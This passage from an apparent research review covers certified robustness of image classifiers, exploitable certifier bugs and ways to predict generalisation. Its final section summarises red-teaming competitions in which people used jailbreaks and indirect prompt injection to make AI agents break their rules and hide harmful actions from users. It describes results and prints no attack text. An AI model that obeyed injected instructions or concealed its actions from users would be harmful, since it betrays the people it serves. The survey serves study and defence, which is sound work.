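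Casadio and colleagues tested these relations on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using Marabou, a newer verifier than Reluplex. They trained one network with a penalty for violating Lipschitz robustness. Standard robustness then held for all 200 test pictures, but classification robustness held for only 34% of them, and Lipschitz robustness for none. With ordinary training, standard robustness held for 0.5% of the pictures and classification robustness for 1.5%.

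They conclude that training for a stronger property makes it easier to verify a weaker one. But the settings favoured this result, because the Lipschitz penalty was meant to keep output changes within 1 at the edge of the budget, while the test of standard robustness allowed changes of up to 10.

### The constant classifier

A classifier that gives every image the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it satisfies both standard and Lipschitz robustness. But it is right only 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes.

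In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give an example based on *randomised smoothing*. This method classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added, takes the most common answer, and calculates a certified radius from how often it occurs. Suppose a classifier gives one fixed answer to 75% of the noisy copies of any picture and another to the rest. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the method certifies every picture, whatever it shows, to an ℓ2 radius of about 0.34.

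Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so the constant classifier's certified accuracy is also 10%, which shows that the classifier is poor. But the measure assumes that the original label stays correct for every change within the budget. If a permitted change turns the picture into something else, a network can raise its certified accuracy by ignoring a change it should respond to.

### Digits that change while the answer stays the same

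Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found this problem in networks trained on MNIST digits. They looked for small changes to an image that alter which digit people see but not the network's answer, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. They call the underlying fault *excessive invariance*.

The automatic method takes a test digit and searches for a training picture of a different digit that closely matches it after small rotations and shifts. It then makes the test digit look as much like that picture as the budget allows. The method produced 100 pictures for each type of budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.

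Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the digit the same new label.

| Alteration | Pictures that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A small number of pixels changed freely, by computer | 55% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.3, by computer | 21% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
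| Each pixel changed by up to 0.4, by computer | 37% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful pictures in the second row had an average of 26 changed pixels out of 784.

They tested the pictures on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 computer-made pictures at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof correctly shows that the network's answers stay the same, but it is a mistake to assume that the correct answers do too.

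More robust networks did worse on these pictures. Among the computer-made pictures that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, a standard network gave people's new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. These figures come from at most a few dozen pictures, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with a range of budgets and found that larger budgets led to less agreement with people. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than the standard one.

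Ordinary tests don't reveal the fault because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits and few pictures that fall between two classes. Within the data set, a network can therefore rely on features that are more stable than the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, although it shouldn't define one. Training on rotated and shifted digits increased agreement with people, but at large budgets the networks still did worse than the standard network.

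These results also weaken the argument of Yang and colleagues that image classes are far enough apart for a perfect robust classifier to exist. If the distance they measured between MNIST classes held for all possible digits, every budget below about 0.37 would be safe. But people recognised a different digit in more than a fifth of the pictures altered by at most 0.3. Classes can therefore be much closer together for people than they are in a data set.

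A smaller budget would reduce the problem, but no simple distance can remove it. Tramèr and colleagues show that if a distance always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, it would solve the classification task, because one could give any picture the label of its nearest neighbour.

Small changes can also alter what people see in photographs, though there is less evidence for this. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which changes of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson and colleagues found some pictures altered in this way even at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

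### Training a network to be certifiable

Most adversarially trained networks are hard to certify, so researchers use *certified training*, which includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss. The most common method, *interval bound propagation*, replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of values each unit in the network could produce.

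The method is fast but imprecise because it treats the units as if they varied independently. Suppose two units copy the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

The two kinds of training approximate the worst possible loss from opposite sides:

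loss on the attack's picture ≤ worst possible loss ≤ loss calculated from the ranges

Adversarial training minimises the left side, which can leave the network hard to certify. Training only on the right side gives a network that is easy to certify but much less accurate, because it must keep even the imprecise ranges small. The best recent methods therefore combine the two.

The methods of De Palma and of Melis and colleagues add *distillation*, in which one network (the student) learns partly by imitating another (the teacher). The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design as the student. The student imitates the teacher's features in De Palma's method, and the teacher's confidence in each label in Melis and colleagues' method. This table compares Melis and colleagues' teachers and students.

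| Data set and budget | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Teacher under AutoAttack | Student under AutoAttack | Student's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

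Making a network certifiable lowers its accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but by almost 20 points on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. This loss is in addition to the accuracy already lost to adversarial training. At that perturbation size, De Palma's student network had 55.13% accuracy, 23 points below its teacher's 78.16%.

On both photograph data sets, the student also did worse than the teacher under attack. The teacher's figures are only upper bounds on its robustness, but AutoAttack is a strong attack, so the teacher is probably more robust. A developer who chooses the student gains a proof but may lose some actual robustness.

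Distillation has reduced the loss of accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255, it raised the accuracy of De Palma's networks from 79.83% to 81.59% and their certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, it raised accuracy by about 1 point and made no clear difference to certified accuracy. SortNet, which has a built-in Lipschitz limit, has a higher certified accuracy at 8/255, 40.39%, with 54.84% accuracy.

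The MNIST result has a different problem, because a change within the budget of 0.3 can turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues could do this to 21% of a sample of test digits. If their sample was typical, a certified accuracy of 94% means that at least 15% of test digits are certified but can also be turned into another digit. For these digits, the certificate guarantees that the network will keep its original answer after that change, which people would consider wrong.

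### Errors in the certifier

A mathematical proof that a method is sound doesn't guarantee that the program implementing it is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) identifies exploitable errors in a published certifier by Leino and colleagues. That certifier calculates limits on how fast a network's scores can change, then uses them to certify individual answers.

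The researchers started with an ordinary, non-robust MNIST network that had 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved all the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer. These changes cancel out, so the network behaved the same. But the very small weights triggered a bug that made the certifier calculate limits that were far too low. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58.

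Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the 10,000 test pictures, all of which the certifier had marked as robust. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 13%. Someone could exploit the bug by publishing a network online and advertising its certified accuracy. Checking the claim with the same certifier would appear to confirm it.

The certifier had two other errors. It approved any answer in which all the scores were equal, however large the allowed perturbation, so an attacker could search for inputs that produced such scores. Rounding could also turn very small weights into zero, which made the network seem unable to change its scores.

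Even without programming mistakes, the method for calculating the limits could produce certificates that overstate a network's robustness. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a limit that is too low.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that the code meets its specification. The replacement approaches the limits from above and uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. On a robustly trained MNIST network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of answers, compared with 95.76% for the original certifier. On CIFAR-10, the two certified accuracies differed by 0.22 percentage points. The errors therefore seem to have mattered little for these networks, which had not been tampered with, although they were serious for a deliberately altered one.

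The replacement handles only simple network designs. Its proof assumes some standard mathematical facts and doesn't cover some rounding issues. Reluplex has a similar weakness, because it uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee correct results.

### Whether certified robustness provides security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make models secure, even when the certifier works correctly. A certificate guarantees only that no input within a certain distance gets a different answer, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In a test, the researcher knows the correct label and that the picture is unaltered, but a deployed system doesn't have this information. If an attacker has already altered a picture, the network's wrong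 answer can have a certificate too, so a certificate can't show whether a picture has been attacked.

They add that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who can see the certified radius knows how far they have to search for an adversarial example, and the same group used this information to guide attacks in earlier work. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other protections, so that certificates provide "more security theater than actual security".

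Certified accuracy still limits how much an attacker can achieve, even if a single certificate can't identify an attack. Any successful attack within the budget must start from a picture that the network already mislabelled or that had no certificate. For Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, at least 65.08% of the test pictures are safe from changes of up to 2/255, even if the attacker can see every certificate. About the same share of new pictures should be safe, provided they resemble the test set.

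Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the budget, and that partial protection can improve security, but they expect false confidence to outweigh the benefit. They support this prediction about people's behaviour mainly by comparing robustness guarantees with privacy guarantees, which companies can also use as advertising.

Their objection about the budget is harder to answer, because an attacker doesn't have to stay within it. A small rotation can change the values of many pixels by far more than the budget. A certificate for one measure of distance may also give little protection against an attacker who uses another.

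## Predicting generalisation with a verifier

A verifier cannot directly check that a controller will work in conditions it never encountered in training, because specifying that property would require the right output for every possible input. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) instead used a verifier to prove a limit on how far separately trained networks can disagree. They treated close agreement as evidence that the networks generalise.

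They call their premise the "Karenina hypothesis", after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike but every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Because training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, two networks of the same design learn somewhat different rules from the same data, even if both do well on familiar inputs. If both rules are right, the networks should also give similar outputs on unfamiliar inputs, but if the rules are faulty, the outputs will probably differ, because there are many ways to be wrong.

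### How the selection works

A developer trains several networks that differ only in their random starting conditions and keeps those that do well on familiar inputs. The developer then specifies the new domain as a range of values for each input.

The verifier compares two networks at a time. The developer joins them into one larger network that passes the same input to both, and uses the verifier to check whether any input in the domain makes their outputs differ by at least α. The developer then runs a binary search over α to approximate the largest disagreement in the domain.

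A network's *disagreement score* is its largest disagreement with each other network, averaged over those networks. The developer removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats until the remaining scores are nearly equal.

Suppose three networks have learned to double numbers from examples between 0 and 1, and the new domain runs from 0 to 10. Given an input x, network A outputs 2x and B outputs 2.1x. C outputs 2x up to x = 1, but stays at 2 for anything larger. Between 0 and 1, their outputs differ by at most 0.1.

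To compare A and C, the developer starts with a range of 0 to 40 for their largest disagreement and asks whether they can differ by 20 or more. They can't, but they can differ by at least 10, 15 and 17.5. They can't differ by 18.75 or more, so after five questions the developer knows that the largest disagreement is between 17.5 and 18.75. The exact value is 18, at x = 10, where A outputs 20 and C outputs 2.

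| Network | Largest disagreements | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 with B, 18 with C | 9.5 |
| B | 1 with A, 19 with C | 10 |
| C | 18 with A, 19 with B | 18.5 |

The developer removes C. A and B now both have a score of 1, so the process stops. Without using the correct answers, the developer has found the two networks that still double large numbers, though B is off by 5%.

### Results on control and arithmetic

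In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), an extended version of the paper, Amir, Maayan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In Cartpole, a network balances a pole on a moving cart, and the new domain has a much longer platform. In Mountain Car, a network drives a car out of a valley, and the new domain puts the goal farther up the hill and starts the car rolling away from it.

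Aurora is a network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. In training, it started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the connection's capacity. In the new conditions, it started at 2 to 8 times capacity, which causes heavy data loss. For the arithmetic task, networks learned to add the first two of ten numbers between −10 and 10, and the new numbers ranged from −1,000 to 1,000.

All the networks did well in training conditions. Amir and colleagues also tested each one in the new conditions to see which were good there. The last column of the table gives the chance that three networks picked at random would all be good.

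| Task | Networks | Good in new conditions | Chance for three random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 5 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 12 | 39% |
| Aurora, short training episodes | 16 | 7 | 6.3% |
| Aurora, long training episodes | 16 | 11 | 29% |
| Addition | 10 | 5 | 8.3% |

In each of the five experiments, the method kept three networks, all of them good. (For Mountain Car, the main text lists five survivors, but these seem to combine the results of different removal rules.) The method also discarded many good networks, including nine of the 12 good ones for Mountain Car.

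The chance that random picking would produce five such successes is about 1 in 93,000. This figure overstates the evidence, because the method picks networks that resemble each other and so are likely to succeed or fail together. If the three survivors always succeeded or failed as a group, the chance would be about 3.5%, so luck would still be an unlikely explanation.

The addition experiment was an easier test than it looks, because Amir and colleagues trained 50 networks but ran the selection on only the five best and the five worst, leaving out the 40 in between. The selected networks were also good only relative to the others, since each one's largest error on 5,000 new sums was between 57 and 85.

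### Cheaper searches

A developer could use a gradient-based attack instead of a verifier to look for the largest disagreement. An attack can miss it, which makes a bad network's score too low and may keep the network from being removed. Amir and colleagues tried this approach on the control tasks with three removal rules: removing the worst quarter of the networks, removing every network above the largest gap in the scores, and applying whichever of these two rules removes more networks.

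| Task | Attack | Pairs where the attack matched the verifier, of 120 | Removal rules that left a bad network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, long episodes | One step | 111 | 0 of 3 |
| Aurora, short episodes | One step | 70 | 1 of 3 |
| Aurora, short episodes | PGD | 104 | 1 of 3 |
| Cartpole | Adapted PGD | 56 | 3 of 3 |
| Mountain Car | Adapted PGD | 38 | 3 of 3 |

They also compared the networks on 1,000 random inputs. This left bad networks on Mountain Car and in the short-episode Aurora experiment, but not in the other three experiments. On Cartpole, removing the worst quarter left the same three networks as with the verifier.

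The verifier was therefore the most reliable option, but the alternatives were fairly weak. From their description, the attacks appear to have used a single starting point in the middle of the domain, and 1,000 inputs is a small sample. A search with many starting points might close much of the gap with the verifier, with far less computation than a proof.

### When bad networks agree

The verifier proves only that the surviving networks give similar outputs. If network B in the invented example had also stopped rising at x = 1, B and C would have agreed closely, and the method would have removed A, the only correct one.

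Amir and colleagues tested for this danger in Mountain Car, where good networks were in the majority and might have survived selection for that reason alone. They reran the selection with the same four bad networks and every possible smaller group of good ones. The table gives the chance that a network picked at random is good, before and after selection.

| Good networks | Bad networks | Before selection | After removing the worst quarter | After removing those above the largest gap |
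|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 67% | 95% | 99% |
| 6 | 4 | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 74% | 87% |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 54% | 63% |

Selection improved the odds every time, but it often left bad networks when good ones were scarce. With four good and four bad networks, removing the worst quarter left at least one bad network in 372 of 495 cases. The paper's statement that the method removed every bad network in all evaluations is therefore true only of the main experiments. A developer who doesn't know how many networks are good can't tell which row applies.

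Good networks also differ from one another. Among the networks that the method removed, the largest disagreement within a pair was smaller for good networks than for bad ones in every experiment, but the difference ranged from 21% to 63%. Some tasks also have several right answers. One good driver may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and the method would count this as disagreement. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single solution.

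The developer also has to decide what counts as disagreement. For Cartpole and Mountain Car, Amir and colleagues compared outputs only where both networks pushed in the same direction, which excludes disagreements about direction. Choosing the domain takes expertise too. For Aurora, someone had to translate "heavy congestion" into ranges for 30 inputs. It is hard to see how anyone could describe "streets at night" as a range for each camera pixel.

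Network size also limits the method. The largest network in these experiments had 80 hidden units. Sixteen networks make 120 pairs, and each pair takes many verifier queries. The Aurora experiments took 24,000 queries in total, 12 of which did not finish within 12 hours. Verifiers can handle larger image classifiers, but usually only for small changes to a single image, whereas this method has to compare two networks over a whole input domain.

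### Agreement as an estimate of accuracy

Measuring agreement between networks on a sample of unlabelled pictures needs no verifier and works for networks of any size, but it gives an average rather than a worst case. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random starting conditions. The classifiers' test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the share of test pictures on which the two disagreed.

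This is surprising, because two networks with 10% error could disagree on between 0% and 20% of pictures, with 20% if they never erred on the same one. Disagreement of only 10% means that at least half of each network's errors fall on pictures that the other also gets wrong. Errors on familiar kinds of picture are therefore much less specific to each network than the Karenina hypothesis suggests.

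Jiang and colleagues proved that average disagreement equals average error if the networks are well calibrated as a group. Suppose 80% of training runs label a certain kind of picture "cat" and 20% label it "dog". The group is calibrated if 80% of those pictures show cats and 20% show dogs. A randomly chosen run is then wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. Two randomly chosen runs also disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

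This calibration condition is hard to rely on with unfamiliar data. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) found that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. Checking the calibration requires labels, and a developer who had labels could measure accuracy directly.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to avoid assuming that agreement equals accuracy. The correlation that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on the original data and on new data often follows a straight line after a standard rescaling that stretches the percentages near 0 and 100. Fitting this line requires labels for the new data, but the agreement between pairs of networks falls on almost the same line and can be measured without labels.

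A developer can therefore fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy. For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the agreement line gives an estimate of 70.7% on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of test photographs. The true accuracy line gives 68.7%.

A refined version of the method was off by an average of 1.1 percentage points on newly collected CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.3 on satellite images. Agreement itself, used as the estimate, was off by 6.0 and 9.0 points. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, the refined method was off by 5.5 points. Agreement did not follow a line there, and a developer could have noticed this without labels. The matching lines appeared for neural networks but not for simpler classifiers.

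*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the agreement method and nine others on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method's predictions ranked the models by true accuracy. For the agreement method, Spearman's ρ was 0.996 on ImageNetV2 but −0.637 on Camelyon17, where the models it ranked higher tended to be less accurate.

It also did badly on data with strong spurious correlations, with a ρ of 0.162 on CelebA. The task is to tell whether a person is blond, and most blond people in the training pictures are women. Networks tend to use gender as a shortcut and confidently label blond men "not blond". Networks that learn the same shortcut will give the same wrong answer, so their agreement can't be used to detect the error. Retraining with another random start can't be expected to help, because the shortcut comes from the data.

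Language models share errors even when different companies build them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In another dataset, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so agreement among strong models does not reliably confirm an answer.

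Shared errors also limit how accurate a majority vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

### Test coverage and robustness

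Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Researchers adapted this idea to neural networks as *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. They hoped that tests with high coverage would expose more weaknesses, and that retraining on those tests would make the network more robust.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Correlation between Coverage and Robustness*, tested this on 100 networks. They trained 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained each three times, adding the adversarial examples from a different attack each time. They then compared eight coverage measures with two measures of robustness, the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change to alter a network's answer.

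Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively with the CLEVER scores (Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29). In a random pair of networks, the one with higher coverage was therefore more robust only about 36% to 42% of the time. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. Of the other coverage measures, only one correlated positively with robustness, and only weakly and on CIFAR-10 alone.

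This comparison doesn't quite test the original hope, because all the networks for a data set were tested on the same pictures, so differences in coverage came from the networks and not from how thorough the tests were. The retraining results are more relevant. Adding adversarial examples to the tests raised coverage by different amounts, but larger increases did not go with larger gains in robustness, and the only significant correlation was negative.

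Dong and colleagues suggest that the coverage measures are too easy to satisfy, since a few pictures can activate most of a network's units. We also can't tell from an active unit whether the output is correct. Disagreement between networks is more informative, because if two networks label the same picture differently, at least one is wrong. Retraining also differs from fixing a bug, because it can change the network's behaviour on any input, not just those that failed.

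The correlations varied between network designs, and the GoogLeNet family often showed the opposite pattern to the others. Both robustness measures are also indirect, and for the GoogLeNet networks Dong and colleagues calculated the CLEVER score from only 50 pictures. The study is good evidence against using these coverage scores to choose a robust network, but it doesn't rule out a better measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested.

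## Capability and resistance to attack in language models and agents

An attacker who alters a photograph has to keep the change too small to affect what the picture shows. Text has no such limit. One extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an attacker can add whole pages. Robustness is therefore defined differently for a language model, as keeping to its instructions and limits even when someone writes text to subvert them.

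In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. In a *prompt injection*, someone tries to override the instructions that the model should follow. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for *agents*, which are language models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. The injection is *indirect* when the attacker puts instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read.

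The usual measure of resistance to attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a model do something it should not. No perturbation budget limits the attacker, so this rate depends heavily on who attacks, what they know and how many attempts they get. A model that refused every request would also have a rate of zero, just as a classifier that always gives the same label is perfectly stable.

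For language models and agents, the counterpart of accuracy is *capability*, meaning how well a model answers questions and completes tasks. If greater capability also made models more resistant to attack, developers could expect attacks to become less of a problem as models improve.

### A capability score

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic comparison of safety benchmarks with general capability. It started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

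To turn each row into one number, they first rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate. They then used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variation.) A model's capability score is the value of that sum for its row.

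Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on one benchmark and 20, 30 and 70 on another. After rescaling, the scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 on the first benchmark and −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39 on the second. With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are always 0.71, so the models' capability scores are −1.52, −0.33 and 1.85. With 12 benchmarks the weights can differ, but the calculation is the same.

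For the 26 chat models, this one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then calculated Spearman's ρ between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, after orienting every benchmark so that a higher score means safer. They report correlations as percentages, so their 81.5% is a ρ of 0.815. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability measure and compared 63 adversarially trained networks.

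| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions altered to fool earlier models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions altered to fool somewhat later models | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks (GCG) | Harmful requests with text found by a gradient-based search | −28.4% |
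| Jailbreaks (human) | Harmful requests in templates written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks (TAP) | Harmful requests rewritten by a language model | −42.8% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Photographs attacked with a budget of 8/255 | −41.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, ANLI and ImageNet-A are capability tests. But the more capable chat models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

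The jailbreak correlations are weak evidence that robustness falls as capability rises. With 26 models, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as −28% or −31% more than one time in ten. The −42.8% correlation is less likely to be due to chance, and the −41.8% for image classifiers is very unlikely to be, because it comes from 63 networks. Ren and colleagues describe all four correlations as low, but the two strongest slightly exceed their 40% limit for "low". For those two tests, it is more accurate to say that robustness fell as capability rose than that the two were unrelated.

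### Why fixed collections of hard examples measure capability

ANLI and ImageNet-A were both created to test robustness. They consist of examples that fooled the models of the time, and newer models are tested on those same examples, whatever their own weaknesses are. Once models stop making the mistakes that the examples targeted, the datasets become sets of difficult questions, which more capable models answer better. PGD instead searches for new errors in each network it attacks. Across the 63 networks, capability correlated almost perfectly with performance on ImageNet-A and negatively with robustness to PGD.

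Results on AdvGLUE support this explanation. Across the 26 chat models, scores on its altered questions had a 65.5% correlation with capability, close to the 61.7% for the unaltered questions they were made from. For these models, the alterations had therefore stopped testing anything separate from capability. AdvGLUE++, whose alterations were aimed at later models, had the lowest correlation with capability of the three text collections.

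However, Ren and colleagues' own jailbreak tests were also fixed, because they used attacks prepared on other models, and scores on these tests did not correlate positively with capability. What counts as a safe answer probably matters too. ANLI tests whether a model can answer hard questions correctly, and a more capable model is more likely to know the answers. A model can pass a jailbreak test by refusing, which takes little knowledge, and a weak model may pass simply because it can't produce anything harmful.

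*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. A developer could do this with the ANLI benchmark just by training a larger model, since ANLI scores had an 86.1% correlation with the amount of computation used in training. The choice of formula can also make a capability gain look like progress on safety. For chat models, the *Brier score*, a common measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

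The Brier score adds a second term to calibration error. If a model is 95% confident and right 95% of the time, its calibration error is zero and the second term is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is just as well calibrated, but its second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The difference between the two models' Brier scores therefore mostly reflects their difference in accuracy.

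Some safety scores fall as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues also tested models for knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, scoring models with less of it as safer. These scores had correlations of −81% to −88% with capability.

### How the pool of models decides the sign

Ren and colleagues' correlation of −41.8% for image classifiers appears to contradict the positive correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness that Hesse and colleagues found across 326 classifiers. The two collections of networks differ far more than the measures do, since most of the 326 classifiers had ordinary training, whereas all 63 of Ren and colleagues' networks had adversarial training. The difference in measures is an unlikely explanation, because Hesse and colleagues divide robustness by accuracy, which should if anything make a positive correlation less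 likely.

Accuracy and robust accuracy can be positively or negatively correlated, even among networks that are all adversarially trained. In this invented example, a developer trains networks of three sizes against weak, medium and strong attacks. Each cell gives accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Network | Weak attacks | Medium attacks | Strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64%, 20% | 56%, 32% | 48%, 44% |
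| Medium | 68%, 23% | 60%, 35% | 52%, 47% |
| Large | 73%, 26% | 65%, 38% | 57%, 50% |

Within each column, larger networks have higher accuracy and higher robust accuracy, so ρ is 1. Within each row, training against stronger attacks raises robust accuracy and lowers accuracy, so ρ is −1. Across all nine networks, ρ is −0.63, a fairly strong negative correlation, but someone who collected only the networks trained against medium attacks would report a perfect positive one.

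Bunzel's CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 resemble a column of this table, because researchers built them for the same budget, and the more robust ones tended to be more accurate. Zhang and colleagues' ten settings of one training method resemble a row. The 63 networks would give a negative correlation if many of them share a design but had different training budgets, like Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks.

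Among language models, too, the correlation between capability and resistance to attack depends on how developers train them. Capability and resistance will rise together if the developers of the most capable models also train hardest against attacks, but the correlation can be zero or negative if those developers neglect such training.

### Two competitions to attack agents

People who adapt their attacks to a model test it harder than a fixed collection of attacks does. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Entrants attacked agents built on 22 language models, for prizes totalling $171,800. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings with stated rules, in areas such as finance and health care. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which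 made an agent break its rules.

Attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions. The rate was 5.7% when the attacker addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when the instructions reached it through other content. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden answers, with rates of 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. Attackers got every model to commit every kind of violation at least once.

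More capable models, as measured by GPQA (graduate-level science questions), were somewhat harder to attack on average, but there were large exceptions. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of similar capability. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and more capable, but not correspondingly harder to attack. More reasoning before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant to attack but barely helped o3-mini.

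*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the next competition, which focused on indirect injection. The competition covered 13 models and 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

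Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their correlation with GPQA score was −0.31 (p = 0.3). Because a high attack success rate is bad, a negative correlation here means that more capable models were safer, whereas in Ren and colleagues' results it means that they were less safe.

With only 13 models, a measured correlation of −0.31 is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7, a strong link in the same direction, to about +0.3, a modest link in the opposite direction. Comparing individual models is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3%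 for Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, likewise reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that more capable models were not always more resistant.

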